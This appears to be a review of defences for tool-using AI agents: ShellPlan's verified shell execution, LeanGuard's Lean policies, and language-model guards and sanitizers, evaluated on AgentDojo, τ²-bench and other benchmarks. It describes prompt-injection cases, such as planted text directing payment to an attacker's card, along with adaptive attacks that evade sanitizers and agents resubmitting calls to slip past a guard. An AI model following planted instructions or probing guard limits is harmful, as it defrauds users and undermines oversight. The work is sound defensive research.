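ShellPlan first compiles the command into a typed plan, a tree in which every part has a definite role, such as a program name, literal text, or an output file. The plan also records how the steps connect, for instance that one program runs only if the previous one succeeds. ShellPlan accepts only a strict subset of Bash, a common shell language. If a command uses anything else, ShellPlan rejects it and gives a reason.

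Next, ShellPlan checks every step against the developer's policy. Its specifications for 20 common programs list the options each may receive and how many other arguments it may take, and ShellPlan rejects any unlisted option. These lists are necessary because an option can make a program that normally only displays files change them. An early prototype parsed commands the same way but had no lists, and it allowed 32 of 55 test attacks that relied on a program's arguments.

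Finally, ShellPlan carries out the plan. It fills in variables and file patterns itself, then checks the completed arguments again because their final values may differ from those available to the first check. It starts each program by passing the program's name and argument list to the operating system. For one text-processing program, it also adds an option that disables the more dangerous features. ShellPlan transforms the commands it can fully interpret and refuses the rest.

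Files can change between the check and the moment a program uses them, so ShellPlan checks an output file's location again as it opens the file. Li tested this 1,000 times while another program kept changing where a folder led. ShellPlan never wrote outside the workspace, the folder that holds the developer's project, but 741 of the attempts ended in errors that it didn't handle properly.

### Two theorems and what they assume

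Li proved two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The first, single interpretation, guarantees that the plan ShellPlan checks is the plan it runs. If ShellPlan refuses a command, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its output files. If it accepts one, it starts only programs from the approved plan, apart from a few fixed, read-only checks of its own. It never passes any part of the command to a shell.

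This theorem alone doesn't make a command safe, because an approved program might still do something harmful. If ShellPlan has a specification for every program in the plan, the second theorem, effect containment, proves that the programs can't start unexpected programs and can write only to files that the policy allows. The exceptions are temporary files for sorting, an index that the version-control program Git refreshes, and anything done by helper programs that the developer's trusted settings start.

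Effect containment depends on two assumptions:

- An attacker may control the text that the agent reads and the files in the workspace, but not the programs and settings outside it.
- Each program behaves as its specification describes, and parses its options in the same way as ShellPlan.

Without a shell, nothing parses the whole command again, but each program still parses its own arguments, so the assumption about options brings back the problem of two readers on a smaller scale. Li tested 1,213 options and found no disagreement about whether an option takes the next word as its value. An earlier round of testing had found nine disagreements. These tests are feasible because each program has a limited set of options, but the results apply only to the versions Li tested.

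The theorems also don't rule out an approved program reading private files outside the workspace, or using so much of the computer's capacity that other work stops. Effect containment doesn't cover programs without a specification, such as those that run a project's tests. When Li's policy allowed test runs, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan accepted had effects beyond the policy, and all 44 were test runs. Coding agents run tests often, so many developers would also need another protection, such as a sandbox that limits what any program can change.

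A proof about a model doesn't rule out mistakes in the real software. Li's first two audits found 33 underlying faults in earlier versions of ShellPlan, 14 of them security flaws. In the third audit, none of 21 active attacks succeeded under the read-only policy, but the audit found a remaining gap in how ShellPlan protects a project's Git records when the policy allows writing.

### Safety and lost work

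Li compared ShellPlan with other arrangements on 19 tasks, using ten models. Nine of the tasks contained an attack, six were ordinary development work, and four were designed to call for shell features ShellPlan doesn't support. Nobody was available to approve refused commands, but an agent could try another command or use a separate tool for reading files.

| | No guard | Language model as judge | ShellPlan |
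|---|---|---|---|
| Attack runs in which the targeted harm occurred | 62 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 93 of 100 | 87 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Median delay per task | none | 6.06 seconds | 1.28 milliseconds |

Zero harm in 90 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. In a larger test with other attacks, ShellPlan again allowed no targeted harm in its 250 runs, compared with 146 cases without a guard. Li ran the guarded and unguarded tests in separate batches this time, so the comparison is less tightly controlled.

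ShellPlan was safer and much faster than the language model that judged each command, but agents completed less work with it. The four smaller models accounted for most of that loss, as the results for harmless tasks show.

| Models | Type of task | Completed without a guard | Completed with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | Ordinary development | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Six frontier models | Unsupported shell features | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
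| Four smaller models | Ordinary development | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | Unsupported shell features | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Fifteen of the 19 lost tasks involved features that Li had chosen because ShellPlan would refuse them. Such tasks made up 40% of the harmless ones, so the overall figure of 74 out of 100 is a poor guide to how many tasks would be lost in ordinary use. The smaller models' loss of four ordinary tasks could be due to chance.

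Much of the difference between models came from what they did after a refusal. ShellPlan refused at least one command in 54 of the harmless runs, but the agents still completed the task in 36 of them, 27 times by rewriting the command themselves. ShellPlan checked each new command from the beginning. This works well if the agent can find another way to write the command, which the frontier models usually could but the smaller ones often couldn't.

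### What still goes to a person

In normal use, when ShellPlan refuses a command, it refers the command to the developer. Refused commands include those that use unsupported syntax, run programs the policy doesn't allow, or run programs such as Python that can execute arbitrary code.

To see how often this would happen, Li replayed 60 recorded runs of agents working on real software projects. In the 48 runs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps, or about 75%. In the other 12 it accepted none of 108, because the agent began every command by changing to the project's folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Folder changes and a program for displaying files with line numbers accounted for 198 of the 221 refusals across all the runs. Li suggests supporting both.

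Until then, a developer using an agent like the one in those 12 runs would have to approve nearly every command. The theorems don't cover commands that a person approves, and people who see many approval requests tend to approve almost all of them.

### When the single reading is wrong

A guard and a shell can interpret the same command differently. ShellPlan avoids this by running its own interpretation, but the agent wrote the command for Bash. If ShellPlan's interpretation differs from Bash's, the command may be safe and still give the wrong result.

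Li therefore compared ShellPlan's output with Bash's. The outputs were identical for all 343 commands compared from the SWE-bench Verified runs. Li also tried 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands paired with English descriptions. ShellPlan accepted 434 of them, and one of those had a different meaning in ShellPlan than in Bash. ShellPlan failed to pass text from one part of the command to another, so the output was missing words that Bash would have printed. The command changed no files, but an agent relying on its output would have continued with incomplete information and no error message.

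## Repairing an agent's tool call or explaining the refusal

When ShellPlan refused a command, frontier models usually finished the task by writing the command another way, while smaller models often couldn't. A guard can help an agent past a refusal by giving its reasons, or it can repair the call. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested refusals with and without reasons on customer-service agents, then searched for repairs to the calls their guard had refused.

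### A policy that a computer can check

LeanGuard compares each tool call with a policy written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The agent sends ordinary tool calls and never writes Lean. For the customer-service tests, an authoring tool based on a language model drafted the rules from written company policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. This gave 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines.

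In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item. Text planted in a tool's output tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. LeanGuard refuses the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the customer's account.

A policy can contain three kinds of rule:

- A permit names a class of calls that may run. If no permit covers a call, the guard refuses it.
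- A requirement adds a condition, for instance that the order belongs to the customer.
- A forbid rules out a call even if a permit covers it.

Rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, a rule can let an agent change an order only once, and only after looking it up. The guard records each call before the call runs, so an agent that gets an unclear result can't repeat a refund while the first one is still in progress.

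The guard takes its facts from the company's database and its own record of events. It never treats text in a tool's output as evidence, so a planted claim of customer approval has no effect. If a fact is missing or malformed, the guard refuses the call. Otherwise, a rule such as "the order has not been cancelled" might pass because the order's status was missing.

Let c stand for the proposed call together with the facts and the history. The guard allows the call exactly when all four of these conditions hold:

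1. p(c) is true for at least one permit p that applies.
2. r(c) is true for every requirement r that applies.
3. f(c) is false for every forbid f that applies.
4. None of the checks ended in an error.

Sankar and colleagues also wrote a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean, using a logic for describing the order of events. They proved that the program that evaluates the rules agrees with this definition for every possible history, so any call the guard allows satisfies the policy as defined. Lean checks the proofs once, when the developer builds the policy, so the guard needs no new proof for each call.

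The proof doesn't show that the rules are the right ones. It assumes that every call with consequences passes through the guard and that the adapter (the software that supplies the facts) reports them correctly. In the tests, the adapter mishandled the precision of prices, which caused the guard to refuse 72 calls. This interrupted some work but didn't let a forbidden call through.

### Refusing with and without reasons

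The tests used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three setups, while another model played the customer. The first setup had no guard. In the second, when the guard refused a call, it reported only that the call had not run. In the third, it also listed the broken rules and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

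| | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | none | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | none | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later recovered | none | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

An action counted as recovered if the agent met the missing requirement and the guard then allowed the action. Giving reasons raised the recovery rate for refused actions from 5.5% to 9.1%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Agents immediately repeated the forbidden call 30% of the time after a refusal without reasons, compared with 22% after a refusal with reasons.

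The effect on whole tasks is less certain. Bare refusals significantly lowered task completion compared with no guard (p = 0.007). When refusals included reasons, completion was 1.8 percentage points lower than with no guard (p = 0.21) and 2 points higher than with bare refusals (p = 0.13), but neither difference was significant.

Recoveries can explain only part of that gain. The gain was about 28 more completed tasks out of 1,390, but completed tasks that included a recovery rose by only ten, from 25 to 35. Each model attempted each task once per arrangement, and the simulated customer's behaviour varied, so chance may account for much of the rest.

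Chance may also explain why the largest model completed fewer tasks with reasons than with bare refusals, 71.2% compared with 75.9%. It solved 43 tasks with bare refusals that it failed with reasons. In 35 of those failures, the agent never received a refusal, so the reasons can't have caused them. The smallest model recovered five actions in each arrangement and repeated forbidden calls equally often. As with ShellPlan, a weak model may be unable to use the help.

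Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of the 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard they carried out none, whether or not the refusals came with reasons. This follows from the design, because the guard applies the same rules to every revised call. Giving reasons made the agents more likely to recover but couldn't make the guard enforce the policy more strictly.

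Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard with reasons on DTap, a prompt-injection benchmark. Direct attacks, in which the attacker's text comes with the request, succeeded in 57.9% of runs without the guard and 5.9% with it. But the agents had permission only to read records, and their completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The phone-company tasks are a fairer test because harmless work there rarely required changing a record. Completion stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

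The guard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 direct and indirect attacks that still succeeded on DTap. The harm was in the agent's reply, for example a false bill amount. A guard that checks only tool calls can't prevent this.

### When a language model gives the reasons

LeanGuard's rules are exact, but many guards are language models that judge each call and can be wrong. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained such a guard. It predicts whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call follows a planted instruction, and whether the call is safe, and it writes a short analysis. ToolSafe adds this output to the agent's context before the call runs, so the agent can reconsider.

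Mou and colleagues measured how much the content of this feedback matters. They gave an agent tasks in which tool outputs contained planted instructions, and varied what the guard sent back.

| What the agent received | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Safety rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Full output, with reasons | 7.0% | 58.1% |

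Giving the agent reasons made it safer as well as more useful here. ToolSafe relies on the agent to change course, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes don't take the feedback into account. LeanGuard stops a forbidden call however the agent responds.

Feedback also did better than ending the run. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, a GPT-4o agent completed 42.8% of users' tasks with ToolSafe's feedback and 20.8% when a different system used the same guard model to stop the run. About 1% of attacks succeeded in each case. The system that stopped runs also filtered the agent's input, so the feedback may not account for the whole difference.

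The results for *StepGuard*, whose guard only tells the agent to reflect, suggest that some agents don't need an explanation. On AgentDojo, adding the guard cut successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2% and barely changed task completion, which went from 89.7% to 90.7%. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but task completion also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%. The agent model was different from those in the ToolSafe tests, so comparing the results doesn't show which kind of message works better.

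Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, gave the guard that checks an agent's plan a third decision, "update", between "proceed" and "refuse". Their system, TRIAD, is meant for harmless tasks that a planted instruction has contaminated. After an update, the agent receives an explanation of what to avoid and writes a new plan, which the guard checks again. If the guard returns "update" three times for the same step, the run ends without the action. In 93.4% of 1,885 updates, the guard decided to proceed or refuse after one revision.

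The table shows averages over four agents and two kinds of prompt injection. Both guards use the same underlying model, but only one was trained on when to ask for a revision.

| | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| TRIAD, guard without the training | 5.5% | 26.4% |
| TRIAD, guard with the training | 10.4% | 68.6% |

Before it was trained to ask for revisions, the guard refused much more often. Training more than doubled completed tasks but also nearly doubled successful attacks. Comparing h + R with B, the trained guard is more useful but not safer, unless abandoning the extra tasks would have done more harm than the additional attacks.

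Results differ on how well ToolSafe preserves harmless work. In Mou and colleagues' tests, its feedback increased task completion under attack. When Sun and colleagues ran it on Kimi-2.5, an open-weight model, and planted instructions in tool outputs, completion fell from 57.7% to 10.1%, while TRIAD reached 75.1%. Sun and colleagues describe ToolSafe's message as a generic hint to try safer tools, so they may not have passed on the full analysis that Mou and colleagues found valuable. On τ²-bench, which contains no planted attacks, Sankar and colleagues found that ToolSafe barely affected completion (71.6%, against 72.7% without a guard). Each team reports favourable results for its own guard, and the set-ups differ, so rankings across the papers deserve little weight.

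Letting an agent revise its call also gives it another chance to get past a fallible guard. Suppose a guard wrongly allows 5% of dangerous calls, and its errors are independent. An agent that submits three dangerous versions has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting at least one through. If the guard explains its refusal, a mistaken agent will probably use the explanation to remove the danger, but a hostile agent can use it to disguise the danger. Extra attempts don't help when the guard applies exact rules to trustworthy facts, because it blocks every forbidden version.

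### Letting the guard make the repair

The guard can also look for an acceptable call itself. LeanGuard's search keeps the facts and the history fixed and changes only the arguments. If x is the agent's original set of arguments, the search looks for a set x′ that meets three conditions:

- x′ is on a finite list of candidate edits.
- EditOK(x, x′) is true, which means that the edit keeps the user's intent.
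- The policy allows the call with x′ in place of x.

Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent tries to spend 70 more. The total would be 130, so the policy forbids the call. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it, because 60 + 40 does not exceed 100.

The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first for which it finds a proof. The result resembles projection, which picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, but the search doesn't calculate a distance. If the list is 50, 40 and 30, the search rejects 50 and returns 40. If the list contains only 50 and 60, it finds nothing, even though 40 would have been acceptable.

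A repair can also go out of date. If another purchase uses 10 units before the repaired call runs, spending 40 would bring the total to 110. Sankar and colleagues therefore require a repaired call to pass the ordinary check again using current facts.

To see how often repair would be possible, they replayed the 1,613 policy refusals from the customer-service tests and sorted them by what would have fixed each one.

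| What the refused call needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| No call, because the agent had already done the action | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| No call, because the policy rules out the action | 153 |

Only the 252 refusals caused by argument values were suitable for this kind of repair. The search found a provably permitted edit for 88 of them (35%, but only 5% of all refusals), usually in about 2 milliseconds. For another 47, the search had no candidates to try.

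Explaining a refusal can help in many more cases than repairing the call. In 1,017 of the refusals, the agent needed a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval. Changing a value in the call can't supply any of these, but with an explanation the agent can learn what is missing.

Sankar and colleagues computed the repairs after the runs had ended, so the agents never received them. We therefore can't tell from these tests whether the repairs would have increased task completion. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own. It completed the task in 16 of those cases, but in only 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the search often found a useful correction, but agents that found the correction themselves may also have been doing better on the rest of the task.

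### A permitted call may be the wrong one

The proof shows that a repaired call satisfies the policy and the EditOK rule, but not that the rule captures what the user wants. In the budget example, spending 40 units may be useful if the customer wants to buy as much of something as possible, but it achieves nothing if the customer wants a single item that costs 70.

In 64 of the 88 repairs, the search redirected a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. These edits comply with company policy, but a customer might prefer to keep the old flight if the certificate can't pay for the change.

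Another repair is harder to call a small edit. An agent asked a phone customer to pay a bill that wasn't yet overdue, and the search proposed the customer's overdue bill instead. In another task with the same bills, the same agent was refused with reasons, switched to the overdue bill itself, and completed the task. The switch was correct in that task, but a customer who had asked about one particular bill might not want to pay another.

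Monitor theory did not specify which repair to choose when several would satisfy the policy. EditOK at least requires the designer to state which edits are acceptable, so others can review the choice. It works best when the alternatives are few and clear, such as two payment methods on the same account.

The same problem arises with robots' physical actions. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that can replan unsafe tasks. When a user told a simulated household robot to heat a phone in a microwave, the guard had the robot put the phone on a table instead. This avoided the danger but didn't do what the user had asked.

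In another test, a real robotic arm had to move a knife along a path blocked by a cube. The guard had the arm move the cube first and then carry out the original instruction. This edit added a step but kept the user's goal, which the first edit had replaced. Yang and colleagues report that the guard detected risks with 93.3% accuracy in 45 household scenes, but that figure doesn't measure whether users would accept the new plans.

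### Approval doesn't carry over to an edited call

Some actions need the customer's approval before they run. LeanGuard ties each approval to the exact action, its arguments, the record it affects and the details the customer saw, so approving a refund to a gift card does not authorize a refund to a credit card. Each approval works once, and only while the relevant facts stay the same.

If the guard edits a call that the customer has already approved, the old approval no longer matches, and the ordinary check will refuse the repaired call until the customer approves the new version. The search may take only 2 milliseconds, but the customer still has to answer another question. The guard can run a repair immediately only if the action needs no approval.

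Reusing the old approval for an edited tool call would avoid asking the customer again, but it would defeat the purpose of asking. Someone who agreed to pay 70 for an item has not agreed to pay 40 for part of it. Even an edit that lowers a payment can leave the customer worse off, for example by leaving a supplier's invoice partly unpaid.

The record of approval can be wrong. LeanGuard's proof covers whether a matching, unused approval exists, but not whether software correctly interpreted the conversation that produced it. The tests used a language model in place of a trusted confirmation screen. When Sankar and colleagues audited runs that a second model had flagged, they found a few faulty approvals, including one that omitted the customer's payment limit. The guard then allowed calls based on an approval the customer hadn't really given.

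### Should the agent know about the edit?

Several agent products let an application change a tool's input before the tool runs. With Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the application can approve a call, approve it with changes, or deny it with a message that the model sees. Anthropic's guide to the SDK suggests changes such as cleaning up file paths or adding constraints. For destructive shell commands, an example in Anthropic's hooks reference denies the command instead. Qoder's *user input*, the documentation for another agent toolkit, says that an application approving a call returns "the original or reviewed tool input".

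Products differ in whether they tell the agent that its call was edited. HexDocs' *User Input*, which documents a community version of Anthropic's toolkit, says that Claude sees the result of an edited call "but is not told you changed anything". Tallam's design also hides the edit, but LangChain tells the agent about it by default.

Hiding an edit can cause errors later in the run. If the guard silently changes a payment from 70 to 40, the agent may tell the customer it paid 70 and base its next decisions on that amount. If the tool's output shows 40, the agent may assume an error and try to pay the other 30. An agent that knows about the edit can explain the shortfall and ask the customer what to do.

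Even a minor edit can cause trouble. Suppose an agent tries to save a report in one folder, but the guard changes the path to one in a sandbox. If the agent later looks for the report in the original folder and doesn't find it, it may write the report again or conclude that the save failed. The guard could avoid this by changing every later path in the same way, but it would have to do so for every tool that uses the file.

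The main argument for not telling an agent that its tool call was edited is that a hostile agent could learn the limits and plan around them. For example, if every request above 40 comes back as 40, the agent can infer the limit. Staying silent gives only limited protection, though, because the tool's output often reveals the same information. A mistaken agent needs that information to continue correctly, and the customer needs to know about the edit whether the agent is hostile or mistaken.

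## Language models as editors of what agents send and receive

LeanGuard can repair a payment because the amount is a single value and the rule about it is exact. But much of what an agent handles is free text, such as emails, reviews and web pages, and no exact rule can pick out a sentence that someone planted in a hotel review. Some guards therefore use a language model as an editor to remove what looks dangerous and pass on the rest.

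The main danger is prompt injection. Anyone who can write part of a tool's result, for example by posting a review or sending an email, can plant an instruction in it.

### Two editors around one tool call

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put two editors, which they called firewalls, between an agent and its tools. The minimizer edits what the agent sends, removing data the tool doesn't need. The sanitizer edits what the tool returns, removing instructions unrelated to the user's task. Each is a language model with a short instruction and no special training.

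Suppose a user asks an agent to check the reviews of a hotel in Paris and book a room if they are good. With both editors in place, the first step goes as follows:

1. The agent writes a call to the review tool. Its arguments, I, contain the hotel's name and, needlessly, the user's passport number.
2. The minimizer receives I, the user's task U and the tool's description D. It returns I′ = F₁(I, U, D), which contains only the hotel's name.
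3. The tool runs with I′ and returns the reviews, O. One of them contains a planted instruction to book a different hotel.
4. The sanitizer receives O, U and I′. It returns O′ = F₂(O, U, I′), which has the same format as O but lacks the planted instruction.
5. The agent reads O′ and decides what to do next.

The minimizer's edited text goes to ordinary software, while the sanitizer edits text for the agent, which is another language model. The sanitizer also writes a short explanation of what it removed, but the agent receives only the edited text.

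### Results with GPT-4o

In the main tests, the agent and the editor were both GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. The table shows the AgentDojo results, including those for a detector that flags suspicious text without editing it.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
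| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| Detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |

The minimizer leaves planted instructions in place, so the agent may still follow them. It helped mainly when the attacker wanted private data, because it stripped the data from the outgoing call. Adding it to the sanitizer prevented no further attacks in this test and made the agent complete fewer tasks.

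The sanitizer's effect on ordinary tasks is less certain than the table suggests. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give a headline figure of 74.1% for these tasks but 67.7% in their detailed results, so the sanitizer lowers performance by somewhere between 9 and 15 percentage points. They found nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse with the sanitizer. In seven of them the agent had the information it needed but made a mistake, and in the other two the sanitizer had deleted something necessary. The sanitizer also increased the time needed to run the ordinary tasks, from 511 seconds without a defence to 1,697 seconds.

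### Removing part of a text or withholding all of it

The detector in the table is a small classifier from ProtectAI. According to Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the software usually responds to a flag by dropping the whole tool result or stopping the task. The table therefore seems to compare removing part of a text with withholding all of it, and removing part does far better.

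But much of the difference comes from the detector's false positives. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with no attack present, and ran fifteen detectors on the results. Version 2 of ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of these harmless results, enough to interrupt 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector flagged a message confirming that a password had changed. Two newer detectors, Horizon-Labs and the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, flagged nothing, so withholding the text they flagged would not have interrupted any of these tasks.

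The newer detectors also caught more attacks. When Liu set each detector to flag 1% of harmless results, Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the results containing planted instructions, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught 60.9%, and ProtectAI's detector caught 0.5%. The attacks weren't designed to evade any particular detector, so these figures are upper limits.

Software that withholds everything it flags can lose useful content under attack, even if its detector is perfect. In the hotel example, the planted instruction arrives with the reviews the user wants, so withholding the result loses both. This loss may explain part of the gap between 69.2% and 21.1% in the last column. Measuring how much would require changing only the response and keeping the detection method the same, which this comparison didn't do.

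Developers can already choose either approach. Pydantic, which makes a toolkit for building agents, offers a component that can replace a risky tool result with a fixed message. Mastra's *prompt injection detector* has a setting that instead rewrites flagged text, which is meant to keep the user's legitimate request.

### Weak benchmarks and stronger attacks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't take the sanitizer's 0% at face value. They argue that the attacks in current benchmarks are too weak, often relying on fixed phrases or formatting that a language model easily recognises. They also found faults in how the benchmarks measure success:

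- In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill. The agent then failed even if it ignored the attack.
- Other AgentDojo tasks counted as failures if the agent did the job but also sent an extra message.
- Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's plan even when the agent hadn't chosen them. Without this step, the success rate of attacks on an undefended agent fell from about 70% to 9%.
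- InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its work.

After AgentDojo's tasks were corrected, the sanitizer no longer helped the agent complete more of them under one of the benchmark's attacks. The agent had originally completed 68.0% of tasks with the sanitizer and 60.9% without it, but on the corrected tasks it completed 72.6% with it and 72.2% without it. The sanitizer still stopped practically all of these attacks, which otherwise succeeded about a third of the time.

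The researchers then tried stronger attacks, some of them adapted to the defence, on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks. These succeeded in 30.0% of cases against the sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor, another defence that uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions. The 0% result therefore measures performance against the benchmark's own attacks and is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

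### Tests on newer models

Newer models resist many of the older attacks. In *CLAWGUARD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models on AgentDojo, InjecAgent and a third benchmark. Undefended models resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks, which leaves an editor little to prevent on those tests. The models did worse when the attack was in a tool's description or in a skill file, which gives an agent instructions for a kind of task. On three benchmarks of such attacks, their average resistance ranged from 56.67% to 75.86%. A sanitizer that edits only what tools return would leave a tool's description unchanged.

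Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested the two firewalls on newer models in a harder setting. They removed a necessary detail from the user's request in each of 89 command-line tasks and put it in a file or other material that the agent was likely to read, next to an unrelated instruction. A good agent would use the detail and ignore the instruction. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 mini.

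| | Tasks solved | Unrelated instruction carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35.7% | 64.6% |
| Both firewalls | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| SIC, which rewrites every tool result | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| PromptArmor, which edits only flagged results | 28.4% | 43.2% |
| Spotlighting, which marks results as untrusted | 34.1% | 28.4% |
| A reminder of the user's instruction | 30.2% | 15.1% |

SIC almost eliminated the unrelated actions, but it also removed the details the agent needed. The firewalls did both to a lesser extent. Reminding the agent of its task deleted nothing and did slightly better than the firewalls on both measures. Each defence had only one run on this model, however, so small differences may be due to chance.

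The firewalls did much worse with two other models. The share of tasks solved fell from 36.0% to 3.0% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 26.8% to 4.1% with Qwen-3.6. With the firewalls, these agents rarely carried out the unrelated instruction, mostly because they never received it. The planted text reached them in only about 6% or 7% of runs, compared with about 84% without the firewalls.

This test is difficult for editors because every task depends on an instruction the user didn't give. The unrelated instructions were also harmless, so the results don't measure protection against attacks. But coding agents often have to follow directions they find in a project's files, and an editor that removes those directions stops them from doing the work. Some agents can tell the instructions a task needs from unrelated ones without an editor. With no defence, Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of the unrelated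 instructions it saw, while GPT-5.5 ignored only 27%.

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) compared three filters that delete planted instructions from documents before a model reads them: a keyword filter, a small classifier, and PromptArmor, which uses a large language model. PromptArmor did worst. After it filtered the documents, models still followed the planted instructions 66.3% of the time on average.

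### Redaction by fixed patterns

Zhao and colleagues' ClawGuard system edits text without a language model. It checks each tool call against a library of patterns for sensitive data, such as the format of a cloud service's access key, and replaces any match with a placeholder that names the kind of data removed. It does the same to the tool's result before the agent reads it.

ClawGuard then checks the redacted call, the version that will actually run, against lists of forbidden and permitted commands, files and network addresses. If any part of the call is forbidden, it blocks the call. If some part is on neither list, it asks the user.

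Developers can read and test redaction patterns, and the same text always produces the same edit. Planted text can't create an exception to a pattern. But the method finds only secrets whose format someone has described in advance, so it would catch a standard access key but miss a confidential plan written in ordinary sentences. Redaction also doesn't suit a tool that needs the secret. In one example, the user asks for a script that connects to an online service, and the agent writes it with a placeholder for the key, so the user has to supply the real one when running the script.

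Fixed rules can also remove some planted instructions. *SPILLWAY* (2026) replaces three kinds of text with an inert placeholder: passages in the format that a benchmark uses for its attacks, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. The first rule should work very well on that benchmark, but this would be weak evidence of how well it handles attacks in other formats. The third would also remove a true notice from a supplier that had changed banks.

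### A reader without a grammar

Unlike HTML, a language model has no published grammar that specifies which texts it will treat as instructions. It learned how to respond from examples, and its response can depend on the exact wording, the rest of the conversation and chance. Nobody can therefore prove that the editor and the agent will interpret a text the same way. Researchers can only try many texts and count how often the agent does something it shouldn't.

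Using the same model as sanitizer and agent doesn't guarantee that the two will agree. As the sanitizer, GPT-4o is prompted to look for planted instructions in a single tool result, while as the agent it processes the edited result as part of a longer conversation and tries to complete a task. Different models can agree quite well, though. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and used Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo as the sanitizer, fewer than 1% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded. But this measures agreement only on attacks that most models detect.

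Encoding can make a browser treat text purely as data, but no known encoding does this for a language model. Spotlighting, which marks every tool result as untrusted, comes closest in the tests above, but GPT-5.4 mini still carried out the unrelated instruction in 28.4% of runs. Removing suspicious punctuation isn't a good substitute. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) notes that models accept many different marks as boundaries between pieces of data, so a sanitizer would have to strip so many characters that it would damage web addresses and file paths.

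Even a complete grammar wouldn't show which instructions to remove, because that depends on what the user wants. A bill contains an instruction to send money to an account. If the user has told the agent to pay that bill, the agent needs the instruction, but the same words in a stranger's email may be an attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the few attacks that got past the sanitizer on InjecAgent to planted requests that looked like a normal part of the task.

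### What a mistaken or misled editor can change

An editor that writes a new version of a text can add things as well as remove them. In one AgentDojo task, a user wanted hotels in Paris and London within a budget, and the agent asked a tool for the prices of four hotels. The minimizer replaced their names with those of four famous hotels the agent hadn't asked about, including the Savoy. In another call, it replaced four hotel names with "Paris Hotel" and "London Hotel". Its instructions were to leave out unnecessary information, but nothing in the design ensured that the new arguments came from the old ones.

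These errors involved no attacker and only spoiled a price search. The same kind of error in a payment could send money to someone neither the user nor the agent chose.

The sanitizer also damaged harmless text. It flagged a genuine bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. In another task, it deleted a valid account number as possible fraud because the number differed from that of the user's landlord, and the agent received an empty result. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report elsewhere that the sanitizer had no false positives on AgentDojo. The instructions they print with these two examples are stricter than those for the main tests, which may explain the difference.

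An attacker can also mislead the editor, because it has to read the planted text to remove it. This can happen even when the editor has no aims of its own, as in trusted editing. In one test, the sanitizer passed on a planted request with a note that it looked legitimate, and the agent sent a message for the attacker. In another, the edit made the planted instruction plainer than in the original, and the agent booked a hotel the user hadn't asked for. HTML sanitizers have similarly turned harmless text into working scripts.

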